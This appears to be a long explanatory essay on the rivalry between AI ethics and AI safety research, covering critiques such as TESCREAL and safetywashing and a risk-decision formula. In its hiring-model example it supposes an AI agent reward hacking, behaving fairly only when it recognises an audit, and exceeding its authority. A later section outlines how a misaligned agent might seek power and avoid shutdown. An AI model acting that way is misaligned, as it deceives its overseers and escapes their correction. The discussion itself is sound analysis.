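According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that "encode and scale historical inequities" and ask whose interests the objective served. The British police case supports the ethics researchers' explanation better. The algorithm was faulty, but the police had a more accurate option and preferred the one that gave them more suspects, a preference that no improvement to the algorithm would have changed.

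People's views about responsibility do not follow directly from their views about causes. Bristow and colleagues observe that ethics researchers think the causes of the problem are social, and so very hard to remove, yet believe that developers can do a lot about it and should answer for what they build. Safety researchers think the problem is technical, which ought to put it within developers' power, yet they doubt that developers can fix it, partly because a company that stops to solve it may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

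The two groups also tend to hold different moral views. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, since it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. They describe the ethics agenda as egalitarian or prioritarian, since it gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Because of this difference, people who agree on how likely each harm is could still disagree about which to tackle first.

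Roytburg and Miller record a complaint from engineers that they cannot tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model. This is fair when the remedy is supposed to be a change to the model, but some remedies, such as a right of appeal or a decision not to buy the system, do not require one.

### One hiring model, two sets of questions

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applicants, and it selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group for interviews and 18 of 100 from another. The second group's selection rate is 60% of the first's. Under a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate suggests that a hiring procedure may be discriminatory. The model would have to select 24 applicants from the second group to reach that threshold.

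Investigators can use the rule to decide where to look, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law. The number of applicants here is also small, so even if the model favoured neither group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

An ethics researcher would want to know how many applicants in each group could do the job. Suppose 40 in the first group and 24 in the second could, and the model passes three-quarters of them and nobody else, so 30 pass from the first group and 18 from the second. A capable applicant then has the same chance in either group, which is one common definition of fairness. The model still fails the four-fifths test, and there is no mathematical way to decide which standard is right.

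The figures of 40 and 24 need checking too. If the company counts people as capable when they resemble employees whom past managers rated highly, and those managers underrated the second group, the model will reproduce their prejudice even if it seems to treat everyone equally. The researcher would look into where the ratings came from, whether rejected applicants can find out the reason and appeal, and whether the employer or the software company is liable. She might conclude that the company should not use the model.

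A safety researcher could describe the same fault as a badly specified objective, because the company wanted good workers but trained the model to find people like those it had already favoured. Correcting the objective might well fix the fault. The ethics researcher would add that nobody at the company had noticed or minded it, and that the company's next system will probably have a similar one.

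Many people who use "AI safety" in the catastrophic sense would have little to add about a model that only sorts applications, but they would have much more to say if the company also let it search for candidates, write to them, arrange interviews and adjust its own criteria, with little supervision beyond a manager reading a weekly summary. All five problems that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot would then apply to it.

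If the company rewards the system for the share of job offers that candidates accept, the system could raise its score by ignoring strong candidates who are likely to have other offers, which is called reward hacking. It might also ask a candidate's current boss for a reference, and the candidate could lose that job as a side effect. The manager cannot read 5,000 rejections, so the company needs a way to supervise the system by checking a few. When the system tries new criteria, it experiments on real applicants, and what it learned from hiring warehouse staff may fail when it hires nurses.

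A safety researcher today would also ask whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If it could recognise an audit, it might pass 24 applicants from the second group then and 18 for the rest of the year, which would make the fairness test worthless. She would also ask what else the system could do with its access to company email and personnel files, and whether the manager could stop it halfway through a task.

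An AI system could do well on safety and badly on ethics, or the reverse. A hiring system that obeys every instruction and never resists correction will carry out a discriminatory policy if told to, while another that selects candidates fairly might still exceed its authority in order to fill a vacancy.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People often say that AI ethics deals with near-term problems and AI safety with long-term ones. Häggström wants people to drop this distinction because the catastrophe that AI safety researchers worry about may no longer be far off. As late as 2020, he notes, the most ambitious forecast of when AI would transform the world had a median about three decades away. By mid-2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years.

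Bristow and colleagues also object to the term "near-term". They expect bias and inequality to persist for the foreseeable future, and they dislike the implication that people who work on these problems are short-sighted while those who work on "long-term" problems are far-sighted. A harm that happens today can also last long after the system that caused it is gone. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a family's mortgage application, the parents may never own a house to leave to their children, who may then find it harder to buy one themselves.

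The labels do not separate when a harm starts from how long it lasts or how sure anyone can be that it will happen. That certainty usually matters most in arguments about whether "AI safety" is a euphemism, so it is clearer to say which harms people have observed and which they predict.

### Häggström on the hostility

Häggström, a mathematician, says he sympathizes more with the safety side. He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though when he began his essay he had expected to describe two camps that accused each other equally of taking all the attention. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, for example, had dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to ethicists' work, but they did object to being told that their own work was pernicious and should stop.

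One of Häggström's examples is a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that machines replacing us was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that bias and discrimination were already happening and that people urgently needed to confront them. Häggström accuses two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, of quoting Hinton without that addition.

Later evidence supports him on the asymmetry, at least in academic papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 26 AI ethics papers and 6 AI safety papers that set out to discredit the other field's position. But about 95% of all the papers did not seriously engage with the other field, so indifference is far more common in print than hatred. They used a language model to score the papers, and its first scores matched their own only loosely. They also left out social media and online forums, where people are usually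 ruder.

The asymmetry does not show who is at fault. People who think a rival is taking their funding and attention have much more reason to complain than people who are gaining both. Whether concern about catastrophe really draws funding and attention away from AI ethics is a separate, empirical question. Safety researchers were not always polite either. Bristow and colleagues report that some dismissed the concerns of AI ethics as "pet issues".

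Häggström is less convincing when he explains why ethicists dismiss existential risk. He says that they rarely offer good arguments, and gives as a typical example a panel debate he took part in. He then speculates that perhaps they have mocked science fiction so often that they now believe the mockery, or perhaps a disaster that kills everyone equally does not fit a politics of privileged and marginalised groups. He labels this as speculation, but it is the kind of argument from motive that he resents when critics use it against his own side. His third suggestion is more useful because it is directed at his allies. He thinks they should talk less about the vast number of people who might live in the distant future and more about the danger to people alive now, since the first argument makes the problem sound less urgent than they believe it is.

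He wants the two fields to unite against those who would speed up AI development and who play down both kinds of risk.

### Whether the division is a false binary

Bristow and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, go further and call the division a "false binary". They describe a stereotype of each camp and show how badly it fits. People also disagree about whether intelligence can be measured, whether companies should release their models openly and whether AI companies have too much power, but their answers do not divide them into two groups. Both the political left and the political right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Both camps think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same regulations.

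This is a good reason not to infer somebody's whole outlook from "safety" or "ethics" in a job title. It also counts against any version of the euphemism claim that assumes everyone in AI safety has the same beliefs and motives. Sætra and Danaher likewise call the split into two camps "arbitrary and unnecessary".

But even if the division is a poor guide to what researchers believe, it does reflect whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in the two fields mostly write papers with their own side. Bristow and colleagues themselves trace many of the disagreements to a real one over how likely AI is to escape human control. The quarrel was bitter enough that they withheld some of their references because the subject was so sensitive, and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts.

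Some researchers expect that progress in AI ethics or AI safety will probably also be progress in the other, which is plausible for some problems and not for others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that methods that make a chatbot less toxic have sometimes made it more biased against marginalised groups. The two fields overlap most directly on questions of human values. Some papers that combine them use a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to examine whose preferences the model should follow. The more hostile papers question whether anyone can combine the values of people who deeply disagree into a single target for a machine.

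## Critics on the field's origins and on who gains from its language

The most detailed case against the phrase "AI safety" is also about whose values a machine should follow. It comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the distant future, and is now one of that movement's harshest critics. Torres argues that the founders of AI safety wanted a particular future, and that "safe" originally meant safe for that future. Other critics focus less on the field's origins than on who profits from its warnings, and say that talk of all-powerful AI helps the companies that sell AI.

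### Torres's argument from origins

Torres set out the argument on 23 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put AI safety in the news. It begins with people who hoped to use technology to turn human beings into a new posthuman species, spread through the universe and build planet-sized computers on which trillions of simulated people could live. For this they would need genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which they took to include superintelligent AI. They soon saw that the same inventions might destroy the world, through malice or by accident.

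In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* for giving up whole fields of research to avoid dangerous technologies. According to Torres, Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept this because it would also rule out the posthuman future. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", which Torres takes to cover anything that would prevent that future. On that reading, never building superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe.

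These people saw superintelligence as the best route to utopia, since a machine better than any engineer could solve every other problem. They also saw it as the greatest danger on the way there. Yudkowsky therefore worked almost entirely on making it turn out well, and the field of AI safety grew out of that work. Torres concludes that, in the original sense, an "aligned" superintelligence brings about the posthuman future and a "misaligned" one fails to. Torres calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist", presumably because posthumans would replace people like us.

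In this version of the euphemism claim, "safety" is a mild word for a hope, not for a fear as in most versions. Many people who say they want safe AI would reject that hope if someone explained it to them.

### Bostrom's four kinds of catastrophe

Torres is right about part of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which divided existential catastrophes into four kinds. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but can never become posthuman. A "shriek" produces posthumans of a narrow and disappointing sort, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Three of the four descriptions mention posthumanity, so the concept of existential risk did include an ideal.

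By Bostrom's definition, a world has suffered a crunch if it ends war and poverty, stops damaging the climate and lives contentedly with roughly today's technology until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Many people who fear extinction would regard such a world as a triumph. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that the definition puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a fair and sustainable society that makes no great technological progress.

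The paper also helps explain why people who study harm to particular groups distrust this way of thinking. Bostrom classed genocide as a "local" disaster. He called the world wars and the great epidemics tragic for the people they affected, but wrote that for humankind as a whole they were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

Bostrom's discussion of AI, however, has little to do with posthumans. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is one of the bangs. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. People can object to that outcome whether or not they want a posthuman future. Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability and put this one fourth, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. He offered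 the order only as a basis for discussion, but it gives some idea of how speculative the subject was in 2002.

Torres's last step also doesn't follow. If a catastrophe is whatever permanently prevents utopia, an AI can avoid causing one by leaving utopia possible, even if it doesn't build it. A superintelligence that did useful work, stopped when people told it to and let them decide for themselves whether to settle space would cause no catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Some of the field's founders hoped for more, and Torres quotes Yudkowsky on a "glorious transhumanist future". But someone trying to align a chatbot today can want it to obey its users without wanting that future.

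Torres had already separated two senses of "existential risk" in *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023): the colloquial sense, in which everybody dies, and the "canonical" sense, in which the posthuman future is lost. Torres wrote that people should care about everybody dying, but did not believe that an AI could cause it. Yudkowsky had imagined tiny artificial bacteria that multiply in the atmosphere, enter everyone's blood and kill them all at once. Torres found this and similar stories unconvincing. Defenders may reply that a superintelligence would find methods that look like magic to us, but Torres answers that with magic anything could happen, including our survival. This objection is about evidence and doesn't depend on whether anyone hopes for a posthuman future.

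The same essay has an example of why the canonical sense matters in practice. Someone on Twitter asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive, with enough food, to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". A person who cared only about those now alive would find that answer hard to accept.

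### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres developed the argument from origins with Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and founded the research institute DAIR. In a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, they traced the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

- **T**ranshumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves.
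- **E**xtropianism, which looks forward to settling space and becoming many kinds of posthuman mind.
- **S**ingularitarianism, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **C**osmism, which closely resembles extropianism.
- **R**ationalism, here meaning an online community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- **E**ffective **A**ltruism, a movement to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason.
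- **L**ongtermism.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres based their paper on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting that traced funding between organisations, and histories of eugenics. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism. From the 1990s, genetic engineering offered a way to "improve" people within one generation. Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices survived this change, and point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, whose work they consider scientific racism. They add that current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried, have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle.

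*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's own page about the paper, connects this history to the word "safety". It describes a movement that harms marginalised groups and centralises power "while using the language of 'safety'" to avoid accountability.

Both versions of the argument include qualifications that people who repeat it tend to omit. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. In 2026 Torres restricted the charge of extinctionism to the field "as traditionally conceived", so it does not apply to a present-day researcher who tests chatbots to keep people from getting hurt.

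Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on their claims about eugenics. Engineers test a product against its intended use. A company that offers one system for every purpose has not said what the system is for, so nobody can design tests to show what people should and should not use it for. By this standard, "safe AGI" is close to a contradiction. Khlaaf and Myers West made a related complaint about safety cases for AI, and Yampolskiy, who was not hostile to the field, thought that fully autonomous machines could never be safe. Laptops, which people sell without testing them for every use, are a weak counterexample because they do not send emails on their own initiative.

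### Brennan's reply

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are letting the sick die. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will matter more than almost any other technology, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders.

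Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also denies that the fear depends on multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of future people. Most people who worry about AI expect it within decades, and they think the danger is substantial. If they are right, protecting people alive today is reason enough to act. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it".

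This goes too far. Suppose two people agree that a superintelligence would have a 5% chance of killing everyone. One thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never became posthuman, so she would accept a long delay but not a permanent ban. The other would be content for human life to go on much as it is and sees little reason to take the risk at all. They agree about the risk but want different laws. Joy and Bostrom were on opposite sides of this question more than twenty years ago, and a campaign for "AI safety" can include people from both sides without their noticing.

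### A community with its own money and forums

A field's origins also matter if it passes on its founders' assumptions to newcomers. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this might happen in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which also appeared in *First Monday*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examine four ways its members sustain it: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

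Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the result with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of technology. She joins a club that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, then finds forums that debate how AI will shape humanity's future. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time she reads papers from the same forums on making the models safer. One day she realises that this community has guided most of her big decisions and is now guiding politicians and journalists too.

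Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to organisations, media and research projects that spread these ideas. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan adds that members of the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute had documented links to effective altruism.

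Before the study came out, Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, reported that its researchers had suggested, as a provocation, that "AI safety" might be a community rather than a concept. If so, the phrase refers to whatever a certain group of people work on. This would explain why the people Critch had heard did not include driverless cars, since the engineers who worked on them belonged to a different group.

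Much of this description fits any young field, though. AI ethics also has conferences, funders, shared values and a way of bringing in students. AI safety is more unusual in how much it has depended on a few donors and its own forums. People who sympathise with the field worry about this too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem shed academia's baggage "and, perhaps, some of its strengths". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people) says that the field traditionally excluded the public "by design", and that for years researchers, executives and policymakers conducted most of the discussion behind closed doors.

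### What a field's origins can and cannot show

An idea can be correct even if its origins are disreputable. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which people now use to detect racial bias. Whether an AI system would resist being switched off depends on how people build and train it, not on Bostrom's hopes for the far future.

The fear is also older than the movement that Torres blames for it. Burden and colleagues begin their history of the subject with Alan Turing. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, which would quickly surpass human intelligence. People who share the fear also come from different backgrounds. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks before they, as Torres regretfully puts it, "jumped on the 'AI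 doomer' bandwagon".

A field's origins are much better evidence about its priorities than about whether its conclusions are true. If a few donors pay for the forecasts, prizes and careers advice, their idea of a good future will influence which dangers researchers try to measure, and a danger is easier to raise with a minister if there is a number for it. Torres and Ahmed have given outsiders a reason to check the field's conclusions against the work of people who do not depend on its money, but not a reason to ignore those conclusions.

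### Warnings as advertising

AI companies can benefit from talk of powerful machines. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI sustains investment in data centres and computing. Because the promise is vague about what AGI is and when it will come, it is hard to show that a company has failed to deliver. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed, for their own purposes, to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

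The institute argues that warnings about existential risk often have the same effect, since they "paint" AI as all-powerful when it is flawed. Warnings that China might get hold of such a dangerous technology also encourage an arms race, and American governments have responded with export controls. The institute compares this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something makes it famous.

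The charge that these warnings are hype, and so exaggerated, has weakened as the models have improved. AI Now described the systems of early 2025 as shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI. The systems of late 2026 can do far more. But even an accurate warning can be good advertising. A customer who reads that an AI finds software flaws well enough to attract criminals may well conclude that her own programmers should have it first.

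### Rules that the largest companies can meet

Companies might also want the law to treat AI as dangerous. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for example by requiring a licence that only established companies can afford.

In 2024, Bender examined a report commissioned by the American government that recommended making it illegal to train models above a certain level of computing power. Developers of advanced models below that level would need the government's permission. The report also suggested that publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers a company obtains by training it, might become a crime. The limit could, for example, be set just above the computing power used to train the best models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Bender remarked that the bar is always "conveniently just beyond what's already been built".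 She also noted that the proposals left out issues such as the use of artists' work without permission and the treatment of workers who clean up the models' output.

A limit at that level would have left OpenAI free to sell GPT-4, but it would have stopped OpenAI from training anything much larger, which was the company's whole plan. The rule on weights fits the theory of capture better, because it would have hurt companies that give their models away and compete with those that charge. Whether a rule serves the big companies depends on which companies it would burden. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, put its heaviest duties on whoever trained the largest models, so small companies escaped them.

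Bender sees little difference between people who fear AI and people who want more of it. She calls them "doomers" and "boosters", and says their conversation about the technology leaves out the people who build it, sell it and suffer from it. When she described a cheerful open letter from AI companies as the work of the "AI Safety" crowd, many people wrote to tell her she had misidentified the group. She wasn't persuaded, because some of the signatories had also signed a letter calling for a pause. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna later expanded their criticism of the industry in a book, *The AI Con*.

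### Guardians, and safetywashing

A company that warns of a terrible danger may also present itself as the right organisation to handle it. O'Sullivan writes that AI executives have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires a great deal of money, little regulation and decisions by very few people. Each company says it has to hurry because a less careful one might build AGI first. O'Sullivan thinks safety teams give this race moral cover, because ordinary regulation begins to look trivial when a company publishes papers on preventing human extinction.

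Safetywashing means presenting work or policy as safety when it does little to reduce harm, by analogy with the "greenwashing" of polluting products. Gebru and Torres make this accusation when, in Jaiswal's summary, they say companies working towards AGI call themselves "AI safety" organisations while making unsafe products. O'Sullivan makes it against Anthropic, calling its caution "elaborate safety theatre".

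His best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put the company's mission before its profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The episode showed that a structure designed to restrain the company could not do so once its staff and its main investor objected.

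Safety research can reduce a real danger while also improving a company's reputation, as a fire brigade at a chemical works does. To establish safetywashing, a critic would have to examine the research itself and find, for example, a safety test that no model could fail, or one that the company ignores when the result is inconvenient.

Chen, who works at the research institute Data & Society, sees a danger in the word "safety" even when people use it honestly and in its broad sense. He draws on political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans' "right to safety". Truman's administration defined this as freedom from lawless violence, which implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers ended up improving police procedure, and in Murakawa's account this helped lead to mass imprisonment. Chen fears that campaigners who accept "safe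 AI" as their goal will likewise end up asking for audits and reports, with no way to object to surveillance itself.

An audit revealed bias in the British police's face-matching software, so audits are useful. But measuring error rates cannot settle whether the police should be making these searches at all, a question that would remain even if the algorithm were perfectly accurate.

### Ball on who sets the terms

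By October 2026, former employees of the leading AI companies were warning on television that AI might wipe out humanity. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objected that journalists were not questioning them enough. He wrote that nobody had asked where these claims came from, and that interviewers assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Ball noted that the presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only say "Wow" when Hinton told the programme that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

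Ball blames an industry that has set the terms of the debate, with help from a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated the idea that its founders are geniuses whose creations ordinary people cannot understand. On that view, such remarkable creations must also be dangerous. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the industry's framing instead of arguing about percentages.

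Expertise in building neural networks is surely different from expertise in how armies, hospitals or governments will use them. Still, Ball's explanation has a problem with dates. He notes himself that people had been giving these warnings for years, and mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. So the industry may have amplified the story, but it did not invent it. Ball also concedes that the technologists now seem to believe their own myth, so he is not accusing them of lying.

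### Alexander's evidence of sincerity

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), published eight days after Ball's article, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to three claims about why companies talk about extinction: to make their product sound impressive, to distract people from more immediate harms, or to have the law shut out competitors. He calls all three "clearly false".

He argues first that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and gives several individuals as examples. Bengio, a university professor, turned to campaigning in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning who is not worried, now runs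 an AI company.

Some of these witnesses are more independent than others. Alexander says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023, as Alexander's own account shows. Former OpenAI employees may have brought their fears to the company from the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

Alexander also cites what Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, did before the company existed. In October 2013, more than seven years before Anthropic was founded, Amodei discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and others in an exchange whose record runs to 62 pages. He did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped companies could cooperate on safety as more of them entered the field. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually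 work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

The 2013 record is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei made up the danger to sell Claude, because it shows him discussing strategy in private with the founder of the field, years before he thought of founding a company. Awkwardly for Alexander, it is also good evidence for the argument from origins, since this is just the kind of connection that Torres and Ahmed describe. The two lines of criticism therefore conflict, because if Amodei took his fears from a movement with strange ideas about the future, he did not invent them to sell a product.

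### Sincere and profitable

Alexander's reply works best against critics who allege a plan, such as O'Sullivan, who says that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work". Because a sincere belief can still make money for the person who holds it, the reply is much weaker against AI Now, which writes about the effects of such talk and says they match those of the sales pitch.

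Honest people can produce this result without planning it. Suppose ten people start AI companies, and five of them sincerely believe that AI might end the world. Their belief attracts gifted researchers who want to prevent that, journalists who want a story, and investors who conclude that the technology must be extraordinary, so their companies grow faster. Ten years later, most of the leading companies have founders who worry about this danger.

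Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for laws that attract this mixture of support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban bars and shops from selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could sell more of their own alcohol. The founder of an AI company who asks for licences can have both motives. It would be foolish to dismiss her warning because she might profit from it, or to let her write the rules. Alexander reports in his own history that when Amodei's faction argued for safety and Brockman's for business, Brockman's usually won, which suggests that the business motive tends to prevail in a company.

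### Critics who fear control of computing

Some critics think "safety" threatens the industry. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, published *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. His research group had outlined the case in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024).

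The group thinks that people who fear AGI make mistakes about minds and power. They credit machines with human goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation. They also assume that a machine that calculates better than we do would gain unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. The point about power is a good one, since intelligence alone doesn't give someone control. The cleverest person in a prison does not run it. But this is less reassuring if the people in charge delegate their work to AI systems, and companies are already giving these systems access to their email, code and accounts.

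Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project, shares the complaint that fear of AGI draws resources away from the risks of particular applications. But while Bender sees proposals that would let companies carry on as usual, the group expects a climate of fear to produce too much regulation and central control of the digital economy, harming innovation and competition. Both could object to the American report that Bender criticised. It proposed nothing to help artists whose pictures companies had used without asking, but it would have required official permission to train an advanced model and tighter controls on chip manufacturing.

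Both sets of critics worry about concentrated power. AI Now fears that a few companies will have it, and Mueller's group fears central control of the digital economy. Both fears would come true if a government agency licensed only three companies to train the most capable models.

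## Why defenders act on a danger that has not happened

Licensing only three companies might be justified if it prevented extinction, but not if extinction was never going to happen. Critics point out that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Defenders reply that this is no objection by itself, because safety work in any field is largely about accidents that haven't happened yet. Engineers put containment buildings around nuclear reactors that had never melted down, and hospitals test their backup generators while the power is on.

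The defenders' argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic goes roughly like this. Companies are building AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, and hope to make them better than people at most kinds of work. Developers train these agents by rewarding behaviour that looks good, rather than writing out their goals line by line, so an agent may learn a goal that leads to good behaviour in training but to something else afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and much harder to reach after someone switches the system off. A capable agent with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gain power and avoid correction, even if it had no feelings or ill will. If it could also outplan the people trying to stop it, they might permanently lose control and might die as a side effect of what it did next.

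The argument's conclusion depends on four steps: AI agents become capable, they have the wrong goals, they try to take power, and people fail to stop them. Incidents and tests in 2025 and 2026 bear on some of these steps, but the last is still a prediction. Two people might both call the argument plausible and still assign its conclusion very different probabilities. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, given the steps before it, arrives at about 6%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance arrives at 0.01%.

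### "Big bang, low bar"

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, proposes that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price is a Cambridge philosopher who helped found the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not a neutral observer. He thought the principle was obvious but that people forgot it in public debate because it had no slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he suggested his title as one.

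Price's main example of forgetting it is a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted it with serious discussion of "actual risks". It also suggested that such talk benefits technology companies. Price says he takes no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But he calls it "little short of reckless" for *Nature* to have dismissed a warning from some of the field's leading scientists without anything like the expertise or certainty that a danger of this size demands.

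Somebody could accept Price's principle and still think politicians in 2023 were spending too much time on extinction. If *Nature* had said only that, Price would have had much less to criticise. But by contrasting existential risks with "actual" ones, *Nature* implied that it knew the existential risks were not actual.

He compares the dismissal to the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned managers six months before the launch that O-ring seals could fail and kill people. The forecast for launch day in January 1986 was below freezing, and cold made the seals stiffer. Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but a NASA official said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.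 The managers then overruled their engineers. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

*Challenger* is an easier case than AI, as Price partly admits. Boisjoly worked on the rockets he was worried about and had examined scorched seals from an earlier cold-weather launch. Caution would also have been easy, because NASA only had to wait for a warmer day. And people remember Boisjoly because he was right. They rarely hear about engineers who delay a launch over a fault that would have done no harm.

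The most useful part of the comparison is how much NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the shuttle's risk. The managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that the engineers put the risk at about one in 100, a thousand times higher. They disagreed this much even though the shuttle had already flown 24 times. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were about right.

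For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. If three of the roughly 100,000 flights a day, counted over a year, have a serious accident, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. By his own principle the limit should be far lower, since an airliner carries a few hundred people and the Earth has eight billion.

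Airlines can show their accident rate because they have made so many flights, but nobody could show that an AGI has less than a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone, even if the true chance were zero. That figure is a reasonable threshold for paying attention, but requiring developers to show it before they get a licence would amount to a permanent ban.

### The rule as a formula

Price's principle follows from a simple rule for decisions under risk. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the cost of preventing it. Then it is worth acting when

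*p* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives *p* > *C*/*L*. The bigger the loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify a given cost, which is the "low bar" for a "big bang".

This version applies only if acting removes the danger completely. Most precautions just reduce it, so the left side should be multiplied by *f*, the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Acting is then worthwhile when *p* × *f* × *L* > *C*.

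To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that precautions would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, and we count only the eight billion people now alive, the precautions would save 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion lives on average, or 8 million, at $125,000 each. American regulators will typically impose costs of around $10 million to prevent one death, so the precautions would be very good value by that standard.

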